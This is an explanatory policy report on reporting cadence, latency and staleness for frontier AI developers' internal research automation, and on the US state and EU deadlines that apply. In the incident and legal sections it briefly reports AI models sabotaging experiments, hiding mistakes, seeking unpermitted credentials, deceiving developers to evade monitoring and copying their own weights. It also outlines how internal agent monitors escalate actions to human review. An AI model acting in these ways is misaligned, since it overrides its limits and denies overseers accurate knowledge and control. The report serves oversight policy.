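# How Often AI Developers Should Report on Internal AI Research, and How Quickly

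## What is reported about research inside AI companies, and what makes a report late?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. California law counts any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the law firm Baker Botts's summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Frontier developers sell access to their models and also use them internally, increasingly to build the next model. Governments have begun to ask for reports on this internal work, and a report's value depends partly on how old its contents are by the time an official can use them.

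Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Definitions differ on whether this includes models that customers can also use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts a system only if its developer has exclusive use of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside a company, meaning work that shapes its research or core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition suits a reporting rule better, because under the narrow one a developer whose research agents run on a model it also sells would have nothing to report about them.

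Research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the AI research and engineering that people would otherwise do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems can take over each of these to a different degree. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic said that its model, Claude, "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In February, under 1 percent of the work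 was at that level.

### Why public releases reveal little

Once a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that an internal model gets none of this scrutiny, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. The public version of a model is also a poor guide to the internal one. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and they can give internal systems permissions that no customer gets, such as the power to launch training runs. Engineers can also keep retraining and reconnecting an internal system, because no customer depends on a stable version. An internal system has no launch day, so outsiders don't know when to look.

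Stix and colleagues argue that developers will have the most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Even a full set of public benchmark scores would miss much of what matters here, because benchmarks measure what a model can do on set tasks, not how many tasks staff give it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside companies can.

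### What a report could contain

Test results for the best internal model are the most familiar item to report. Charnock and colleagues suggest scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, public benchmarks for AI research engineering and software engineering. However, strong models reach the top of the scale on such tests. Anthropic's models had done so on most of the company's own autonomy tests by its February 2026 risk report, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to argue that its models could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

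A report could also give the share of research work that AI systems do, but that share depends heavily on how it is measured. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, yet three months later Claude led only 26 percent of its research and development. Both figures can be right, because Claude can write code under an engineer's close direction without leading the project. A regulator who received only one figure would form a very different picture depending on which one it was.

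Figures on computing power are harder for a company to explain away than staff impressions. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power goes to running models internally, and what share of the research budget goes to computing rather than people. A rise in either could signal automation. Anthropic has published a different breakdown, which covers safety work. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research, and about 12 percent of the computing power for the AI-driven part of that research. These percentages don't measure how much computing power autonomous systems use in total, which bears most directly on research automation.

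Another measure is the share of AI output that people review. Charnock and colleagues would ask companies what proportion of changes to their training pipelines a human expert checks, and how, and they place this among the four disclosures that companies should make first. Anthropic's figures show how few cases can reach a person. In August about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those a week reached a person. Nobody can judge whether this is a sensible use of human attention without knowing what the monitors miss. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could find out by going back over AI-produced work and comparing defect rates at different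 levels of review.

The last item is safety incidents, such as a model sabotaging an experiment, hiding its own mistakes or evading a restriction. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six such incidents from the previous six months, including one in which a model sought credentials it had no permission to use. OpenAI disclosed them voluntarily. In October, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force called incident reporting a national security duty but did not say how it would monitor compliance.

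Some of this information could be reported confidentially to governments instead of publicly. Chan and colleagues suggest this for subversion incidents, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and the two computing measures, partly because competitors could learn from public reports.

### Three ways to time a report

A periodic report is due on fixed dates, whether or not anything has happened. California, for example, requires a quarterly summary of risks from internal use.

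An event-triggered report is due within a set time after a defined event or change. CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* describes one such rule, under which companies listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. Rules of this type need to define a material change, meaning one large enough to require a report before the next periodic one. There is no agreed definition for research automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes metrics on AI's role in its development work but has not proposed values at which they would trigger limits.

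Standing access means that outside examiners have continuing access or a live data feed, either instead of filed reports or alongside them. Kwon and Casper give the example of nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. AI has no equally established arrangement. The nearest attempt is the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. But the assessment window was one month, and METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, so it is closer to a recurring inspection than to having inspectors permanently on site.

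Rules can combine these. Charnock and colleagues propose a report at every significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

### The steps of latency

Latency is the time between a change inside a company and the moment a regulator can act on knowledge of it. For an event-triggered report, it includes the time the company takes to notice the change, decide that it is reportable and file, and the time the regulator takes to open the filing, analyse it and act.

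A filing deadline may control only a small part of the delay before a report arrives. Suppose AI agents at a company begin to run most of its training experiments, and the company has 15 days to file a report after it decides that the change is reportable. If legislators cut the 15 days to three, the deadline still wouldn't limit how long the company takes to make that decision.

| Step | Day reached, 15-day deadline | Day reached, 3-day deadline |
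|---|---|---|
| Agents begin to run most experiments | 0 | 0 |
| Company notices, in a monthly usage review | 30 | 30 |
| Company decides that the change is reportable | 44 | 44 |
| Company files | 59 | 47 |
| Regulator opens the filing | 69 | 57 |
| Regulator finishes its analysis | 99 | 87 |
| Regulator has an approved response and can act | 113 | 101 |

The deadline is now five times as strict, but latency has fallen by only about a tenth. The stricter rule shortened only the step between the decision and the filing.

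The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that would give developers seven days to report after discovering dangerous activity, including evidence that a model can autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI. A deadline counted from discovery covers the time a company spends deliberating as well as the time it spends on paperwork. In the invented case, a 15-day limit counted from the day the company noticed would let the regulator act on day 99, two days sooner than the three-day limit counted from the decision.

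Analysis may take longer than the month assumed in the table. METR dated its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report May 8, at least nine weeks after the report. METR is not a regulator and may not have started right away, but it knows the subject better than most public agencies do.

The other ways of timing reports involve different steps. A company that reports the same figures at regular intervals does not have to decide whether a change is reportable, but the change is not reported until the next reporting date. Standing access can remove the need to file a report, but someone still has to notice the change in the data, work out what it means and decide what to do.

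### Cadence, latency and staleness

Cadence is how often reports are due. Staleness is the age of the newest information a regulator holds, measured in days or in the amount of progress made since. Both differ from latency, though people tend to confuse the three. A monthly report can contain old figures, and after a prompt report, the next may not come for a year.

Engineers who design sensor networks have a precise measure of how stale information is. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides, 2015) defines the age of information as the time since the most recently received update was generated, and the peak age as the age just before the next update arrives. For company reports, it makes sense to count an update as having arrived only when the regulator has analysed it. Let T be the number of days between reports, and L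 the number of days from the date a report's figures describe to the end of the analysis. The regulator's information is L days old when the analysis is finished, and its age rises steadily to L + T days by the time the next analysis replaces it. The average age over the cycle is L + T/2 days.

| Schedule | Youngest | Average | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly (T = 90), L = 60 | 60 days | 105 days | 150 days |
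| Monthly (T = 30), L = 60 | 60 days | 75 days | 90 days |
| Quarterly (T = 90), L = 15 | 15 days | 60 days | 105 days |

Tripling the number of filings cuts the average by 30 days in this example. Handling each quarterly filing faster cuts it by 45 days with no extra filings, although the monthly schedule still has the better worst case. More filings can even cause delays. *The Age of Information* (2016) describes this problem in communication networks, where sensors that send updates as fast as they can may create a backlog that makes each update arrive late. Similarly, a regulator's office that needs 40 days to handle each filing but receives one every 30 days would fall further behind with each one.

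The information in a report can already be old when the report is published. Anthropic published its August figure for Claude's share of research work quickly, on September 17, but the sample week for its computing figures had ended 59 days before that. The delay is clearer in the METR review, which assessed the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic's researchers were already working with the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in March, two months before the review's date.

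The age of a report in days also doesn't show how much has changed since the information was gathered. Old information does no harm if nothing has changed, and in a slow field a delay of 150 days may be tolerable. Anthropic puts the doubling time for the length of task that models can reliably complete at roughly four months, so information 150 days old is about one and a quarter doublings behind. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same report on the same schedule would be two and a half doublings behind, even if the company met every deadline. A regulator can use information only if it still describes the systems in use inside the company on the day the regulator acts. If research speeds up, which of periodic reporting, event-triggered reporting and standing access would still give a government information that current?

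## How much can change inside a company between two reports?

If a quantity doubles every D days, then T days after a report it is 2^(T/D) times the reported value.

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of this kind in AI, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Estimates of its doubling time depend on which years they include. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) gave METR's long-run figure of roughly seven months and noted that the trend seemed to be speeding up. Globaia, a website that charts METR's data, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, close to Anthropic's rounded figure of four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) measured only from 2024 and found a doubling time of 89 days.

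| Doubling time | Growth in 30 days | Growth in a quarter (91 days) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.3 times | 2.0 times | 17 times |
| Four months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| Seven months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |

An official with last quarter's figures can make a fair guess at today's, because the fastest and slowest rates in the table give estimates that differ by a factor of about 1.5. After a year the estimates differ by a factor of five, so the official no longer knows even roughly how wrong the old figures are.

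By the same formula, to see less than 25 percent growth between two sets of figures, a regulator would need new figures every 29 days at the fastest rate, every 39 days at the four-month rate and every 69 days at the slowest. Those intervals have to include the time spent writing and reading the report.

These figures assume a steady doubling time. If a company starts to work twice as fast, its doubling time halves, and the growth factor between two reports is squared. For a company that had been doubling every four months, a quarter's growth would rise from 1.7 times to 2.8 times, and a year's growth from eight times to more than sixty.

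### What the time horizon measures

METR gives AI agents tasks, mainly in software engineering, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It is not the time an agent spends working, which may be much shorter.

METR also publishes the task length at which the same curve crosses 80 percent, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that this is the better guide to how much work people can hand over without checking it. The two measures can show quite different amounts of progress. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record when METR measured it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes,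 about the same as that of older models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found a similar split in early 2026, when the 80 percent figures were on or slightly below trend.

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its tasks are hard enough to test the strongest models. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that is still a small set, and Todd notes that the longest takes about 30 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR could therefore say only that Claude Mythos Preview measured "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic describes as the upper end of what METR can measure. Todd extrapolated from other benchmarks and got about 40 hours, longer than any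 task in the set. The doubling times in the table come mostly from models that are no longer the strongest, so they can't yet show whether progress has sped up with the newest ones.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring what a regulator would want to know. The company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each one monthly on the scale from AL0 to AL5, using internal records such as Slack messages. Globaia lists the share that Claude led as 1 percent in March 2026, 3 in April, 12 in May, 14 in June, 22 in July and 26 in August. Someone who relied on the March figure at the end of June would have thought Claude led 1 percent of the work, when it led 14 percent.

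Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings and compared a sample with staff ratings. Claude's ratings matched a staff member's exactly 59 percent of the time and came within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time, so the models' ratings were at least as consistent as the staff's. But the levels at which AI "collaborates" and "leads" are adjacent, and more than 90 percent of the work was at one of the two, so a slightly generous rater could move many tasks into the higher one. The steep rise since February is better supported than the exact figure of 26 percent, provided that the raters did not become more generous over time.

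Putting this share into the growth formula would also be a mistake, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent and two more doublings from 26 percent would take it past that. The remaining work may also be the hardest to hand over to AI. Epoch AI's map of research work, which Globaia reproduces, gives best-guess ratings in which AI already leads on writing code and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on and how to divide up computing power. Anthropic found no kind of task that Claude did without human involvement.

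OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The ratio therefore more than tripled in about eleven weeks, a doubling time of at most seven weeks.

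But agent hours are a poor measure of how much research gets done. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, and it does not separate the effect of the agents from the effect of the added computing power.

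The same post shows how quickly a company can rearrange its research in response to a safety problem. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its strongest unreleased model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers used about 85 percent of the freed computing power for other work. A quarterly report giving only total computing power would have shown almost no sign of this shift.

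### Whether research has sped up

A company can hand a lot of work to AI without progressing much faster, because the slowest remaining step limits the overall speed. Suppose that half the time needed to improve a model is spent on staff work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI made the staff twelve times as fast but didn't speed up the experiments, the whole process would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

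Those invented proportions happen to resemble what METR reported about Anthropic. Staff who answered informal Slack polls in October estimated that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company as a whole was moving at about double its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

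METR published its own estimate on November 5, 2026, after working from August 12 to October 29 with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and with interviews with staff. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio of the two rates as 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the newer rate, a report one quarter old would be about seven points behind, compared with about four at the earlier rate.

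METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. They guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. They would not be surprised if the true pace were as low as 1.3 times the old one or as high as 3 times. Such a wide range is reasonable because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. According to Globaia, the ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models, which could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

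Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision. He said that explaining what drives the speedup would show other developers how to achieve it.

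Still, METR's estimate is the best available, and it was higher than those just before it. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more but did not claim a doubling, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The three numbers are too close and too uncertain to prove that the pace rose during the autumn, but they show that an estimate can change within weeks when newer internal models are included.

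The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. A report on its strongest internal model as of the end of June could have been three models out of date by the end of October.

Anthropic's risk reports had already missed some of the change. METR compared the company's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR had criticised the February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By November, METR believed this was happening.

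Short bursts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's index score rose by about eight points between the releases of Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.9 times if the trend changed at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay named after the jump in the score, also gives reasons the jump might not last. Mythos Preview may belong to a larger class of model that used more computing power than the trend would predict, and Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to independent ones. A regulator who received a single report in April could not have told whether the pace had changed lastingly or one model was unusually large.

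### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

A regulator could manage even a doubled pace if it held steady, but some researchers expect it to keep rising. Eth and Davidson make the case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider a company that gets no new chips but whose AI systems can do all of its research. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, and these find further improvements. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of software performance takes more work than the one before.

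The outcome depends on a ratio often written as r, which is the number of times software performance doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. If AI does all the research, doubling software performance also doubles the amount of research done per day. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last and takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is one half, each takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows. If r is 2, each takes about 71 percent as long as the last. In that case, if the first doubling took six months, the fifth would take about six weeks, and by then a quarterly report would cover two doublings instead of half of one.

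Eth and Davidson estimate whether the ratio, r, is above or below 1 by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They conclude that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, which likely outpaces the growth in research effort and would put r above 1.

The estimate is rough, though. The six-month figure is a compromise between about eight months for training efficiency and about four for the cost of running an AI model, and the 95 percent interval for training efficiency alone runs from 5 to 14 months. The number of researchers is also an imperfect measure of effort, because computing power for experiments grew over the same years. If much of the progress came from that growth, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the model predicts.

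Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months however many researchers there are. Forethought treats this as one of two main obstacles to faster progress. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, and could keep doing so. Their reply is plausible, but it depends on efficiency improving quickly enough to offset the delays.

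Companies already describe some of these limits. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. At Anthropic, human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's account of the company's June essay. METR, however, saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR's researchers said they changed their minds about this several times during the investigation and were not confident in their view.

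METR's November data are consistent with two quite different scenarios: Anthropic's pace jumped once and will stay at about double, or each gain speeds up the next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran METR's result through its own model on November 10. If the pace stays constant, 2027 would bring two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, it would bring four to five years, with a small chance of far more, according to Globaia. The AI Futures Project calls its analysis highly preliminary.

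### Whether outsiders would notice

Better data might not resolve the disagreement in time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University with researchers from companies, government and universities. Some participants expected rapid progress towards full automation, while others expected a plateau much earlier. The two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, so each could fit the same new data into its own view. Toner and colleagues conclude that an extreme scenario may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, but they still want companies to release more indicators.

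Since the workshop, monthly automation figures and outside estimates of a company's pace have made it somewhat harder to claim that AI has no measurable effect on research speed. But Toner and colleagues warned that a large acceleration could happen in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act in the outside world. That risk is greater if companies stop releasing their best systems.

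In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The most common reason was that a released model would help competitors. Many also pointed out that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. Those who expected public release mostly cited the need for revenue, since companies that raise billions from investors have to show that they can sell something.

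The question was less settled than the number 17 implies. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer about releasing models that can speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend. The researchers had invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject.

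### An invented case: the pace quadruples on January 10

Suppose a company files a report whose figures run to December 31. On January 10 it starts using a new internal model for research, and its pace immediately quadruples. The report was accurate on its cut-off date, but each day after January 10 now adds as much progress as four days did before. After d such days, the report is missing the equivalent of 10 + 4d days of progress at the old pace.

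| Date | Age of the figures | Progress missing, in days at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | 10 days | 10 |
| January 17 | 17 days | 38 |
| February 9 | 40 days | 130 |
| March 31 | 90 days | 330 |

If the length of tasks the company's models could complete had been doubling every four months, it would now double about once a month. By March 31, the models could complete tasks about 6.5 times as long as the report described, instead of 1.7 times as long at the earlier pace.

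This case is deliberately severe, because a fourfold pace is above the top of METR's range for Anthropic and a real change would probably build up over weeks or months. METR's central estimate is close to a twofold pace. If the pace had only doubled on the same day, the report would be missing 170 days of progress by March 31.

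## Which reporting deadlines already apply?

California already has deadlines for reporting on internal AI use, and so does the European Union for companies that have signed its code of practice. Deadlines in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. None of these rules requires a company to report solely because its research has sped up. The US state deadlines depend on the calendar, safety incidents or changes to company documents. The EU code also has a looser trigger for changes in how a company uses a model.

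### California's quarterly summaries

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

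A developer can choose another reasonable schedule without permission, as long as it tells the office in writing. SB 53 does not define "reasonable" or set a maximum interval, so a company could choose to report every six months, and the state would have to argue that this was unreasonable. The clause also allows monthly reports, but companies have little reason to choose them.

Outsiders can't easily find out which schedules companies have chosen. SB 53 does not require companies to publish their schedules, and the summaries are exempt from California's public-records law.

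The duty also depends on whether the company has made an assessment. Each large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its assessments when it decides whether to use a model extensively in-house. But SB 53 does not set how often the company must assess its internal models. A company that assessed them in January and July would arguably have nothing new to summarise in between.

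There is also no limit on how old an assessment can be when the summary arrives. An assessment finished on January 5 would be 85 days old if the company sent the summary on March 31, or 176 days old if it reported on a six-month schedule and sent the summary on June 30.

Research automation is covered only indirectly. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

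- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Faster research is not on the list. A company might discuss it anyway, because a model that does more research with less supervision has more chances to evade control. But a company could send a valid summary without mentioning how much of its research is done by AI. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report that Claude's share of its research work rose steeply between March and August.

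SB 53 also sets deadlines for published documents. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments, by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

However, to "deploy" a model under SB 53 means to make it available to someone outside the company, so a model that stays inside never triggers a transparency report. Even a released model may have been in use inside the company for a long time before its release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

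### How long companies have to report an incident

The incident deadlines apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. In California, a company must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the company discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell the appropriate authority, which could be the police, within 24 hours.

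New York and Illinois have largely copied California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing a core template. But both states cut California's 15-day deadline to 72 hours, while keeping the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. In New York, companies will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

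The reporting period also begins at different moments in the three states. Suppose that on day 0 a company's engineers see logs that would give a reasonable person grounds to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and that a company committee formally agrees on day 14. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours begin when the company learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, so the report is due on day 3. In California, it is due on day 15 if "discovering" the incident means seeing the logs, or on day 29 if it means formally agreeing that the incident occurred.

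The wording of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is harder to apply. It gives a company 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. It does not specify which deadline applies if the two moments differ. The company in this example could claim that its report was due on day 17. A regulator would probably insist on day 3, because the reasonable-belief test would otherwise have no effect on a company that was slow to decide.

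Shorter deadlines matter less if few events count as incidents. All three states use the same definition. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), tampering with them, and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred also counts.

The remaining type of incident, which requires no injury, is the one internal research agents seem most likely to cause. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether the last condition is met depends heavily on the company's judgement. An agent that hid a failed experiment from its supervisors would have deceived them, but the company could reasonably conclude that catastrophic risk had not increased.

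The first report can be short. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a brief description. Companies in all three states can amend their reports when they learn more, but they don't have to.

### Summaries and audits in New York and Illinois

New York closes the main gap in California's quarterly rule by requiring the new office to agree to any different schedule a large developer requests. Until it agrees, summaries are due every three months. Illinois's rule is unclear about whether a company needs approval. The company specifies its own schedule and communicates it "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", but "agreed upon" could apply to the schedule or only to the updates.

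New York's office can also consider additional reporting requirements when it writes regulations. The RAISE Act's examples include follow-up information after incidents and copies of company frameworks, but the office isn't limited to these, so it might be able to ask for regular figures on research automation without a new law.

Both states do require a company to renew its disclosure statement, which lists its owners, addresses and contacts, when that information changes materially. Otherwise, a new statement is due every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. A company might therefore have to file early because it gained a major shareholder, but not because it developed a new generation of research agents.

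Illinois will also require an independent audit every year under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a framework also starts in 2028.

Under Illinois law, an auditor will check whether a company has followed its framework and the law's other transparency rules, and will assess its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state. The auditor has no deadline, so the 30-day limit covers only the time after the company receives the report. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a quarterly summary, but might not find that its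 research pace had doubled.

Legislators may wait much longer than regulators for information about incidents. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report doesn't have to cover the quarterly summaries. New York's annual reports begin in January 2028, and Illinois's begin by January 2029. Officials in all three states must review incident reports, but the laws don't set a deadline for doing so, and they don't explicitly require anyone to review the summaries.

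### The EU code of practice

The EU's deadlines are in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Companies that sign it report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, also send incident reports to national authorities.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that knew about a cyberattack for weeks before learning that its model had carried it out would have five days from when it learned of the model's role.

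The code covers some events that the US state laws leave out. If a model copied its own weights out of secure storage, the company would have to report this within five days, even if nobody was hurt. It would also have to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The model report, in which a company explains why the risks from a model are acceptable, is more relevant to research automation. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument no longer holds. One of the code's examples is a material change in how the model is used, including how the developer itself uses it.

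So if a company began running most of its experiments with a model it already sold, and this undermined its earlier argument about risk, it would have to update the report. This requirement comes closer than anything in the three state laws to making companies report when they automate research. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, its term for the large-scale risks that companies must assess.

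But there is no fixed deadline for finishing the update, which the company should do within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning that it is needed. The company then has five business days from approving the update to give the AI Office access. It can delay access by up to 15 business days to help get a model onto the market, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. Finishing the update is probably the longest step, because the company has to repeat its full risk assessment first.

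A company must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. It can also skip one if the model is at least as safe as a reference model that meets the code's criteria.

A company does not have to submit a model report or the six-monthly updates for a model it uses only internally. The AI Office may still learn something about that model from the company's reports on its released models. Those reports must describe how the company uses the released model to develop others, and what techniques, including other AI models, it plans to use for further development over the next six months.

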